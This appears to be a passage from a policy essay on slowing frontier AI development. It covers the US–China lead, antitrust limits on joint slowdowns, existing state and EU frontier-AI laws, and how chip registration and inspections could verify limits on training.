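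The objection about China is harder to answer, because no American law can bind DeepSeek or Moonshot in China. If American companies slowed to two thirds of their present pace and Chinese companies did not slow at all, America would lose a month of its lead every three months. The 4.4-month lead on Epoch AI's scores at the end of August would then last about 13 months, and a nine-month lead would last 27. Chinese developers would probably slow somewhat too, since they learn from American models, but a country cannot slow down alone indefinitely without losing first place.

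Amodei wants tight chip controls, which could lengthen the American lead over China and so allow a longer slowdown before China catches up. But the controls also give Beijing a reason to see American talk of restraint as a way to keep China behind.

The third objection is that whoever enforces a slowdown becomes very powerful. A government that can block training can favour loyal companies or keep the best models for its own agencies. This is a practical worry in the United States, where the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in 2026 after it refused to drop two limits on military use. Court review, published criteria and time limits on each order would help, though judges would struggle to review decisions that rest on secret evidence. If one company wins the race, doing nothing also concentrates power.

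### When companies may agree to slow down

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree on a slower pace. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially strict about agreements to fix prices or limit output. Good motives do not make an unreasonable restraint legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an argument by a society of engineers that competitive bidding led to dangerous work, ruling that Congress should decide whether competition is harmful.

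Agreements to limit technology can break competition law too. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the large American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. Those companies held back technology that protected the public, whereas AI developers in a joint slowdown would hold back technology they consider dangerous. A court might accept that distinction, but few companies would want to be the first to test it in court.

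Three options carry less antitrust risk than an agreement to slow down: each company can slow down on its own, or companies can lobby together for a law or develop safety standards together. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites Justice Department guidance under which courts weigh the benefits of qualifying joint standards against the harm to competition. But it also cites a warning from the law firm Crowell & Moring that the regular meetings planned under the White House Accord may raise antitrust concerns.

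A government mandate removes most of the legal problem, because companies that obey the same law don't need an agreement with each other. It also reduces the need for trust, since a penalty can make cheating unprofitable. Even without a new law, the federal government can use the Defense Production Act to approve some voluntary agreements between companies, which gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination "will require government support".

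### The laws that already bind every large developer

Several laws already set common rules, but mostly on disclosure and risk management. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, describes the main American ones. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. From January 2027, New York will require safety frameworks from frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois has a similar law, which Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, calls the first to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

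None of the three states limits how much computation a company uses, how quickly it improves its models or how often it releases them. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

The European Union has stronger powers. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, test their models, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's access to the market and fine its developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover, The Next Web reported. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of sales, 3% of a year's turnover would be about $2 billion.

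Blocking a release is the closest any of these laws comes to limiting how fast AI is developed. But a company that cannot sell a model in Europe can still use it in California to build the next one. Some lawyers also argue that the EU law's research exemption covers testing inside a company. A rule that limits the speed of development would have to cover what developers do before release.

### Checking a limit between states

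States could check a limit on training more easily than a limit on ideas, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity. A few companies make the chips and the machines that print them. Governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory, record who buys it, and look for unregistered data centres with satellites and electricity records.

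Inspectors would then need to know what the registered chips were doing. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. A developer would declare its training runs, and inspectors would repeat short stretches of training to see whether the declarations matched the records.

They would not have to examine every chip. If a fraction $f$ of the chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors checked $n$ at random, they would catch at least one with probability

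$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If 1% of the chips were in forbidden use, inspectors who checked 300 chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. But inspectors can only check chips they know about. That excludes smuggled chips, and a government that wanted to cheat could hide more.

A limit on computation also weakens over time. If better methods mean that a given ability needs only a third as much computation each year as the year before, a hidden data centre too small to matter today could train a model as good as today's best in a few years. The limit would have to fall regularly, and each reduction would need a new agreement.

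Chip records would be least useful for enforcing a wait like the one Amodei proposes, because a chip does much the same work whether it runs a model to write code for customers or to design the model's successor. To tell these uses apart, inspectors would have to see what researchers asked the model to do, which is what companies and armies most want to keep secret.

Under their 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories to check what came out without seeing most of the work inside. An AI treaty could begin in a similar way, with counts of chips and limits on the largest training runs. Such a treaty would leave both sides free to improve their methods, so it would slow the race without stopping it.
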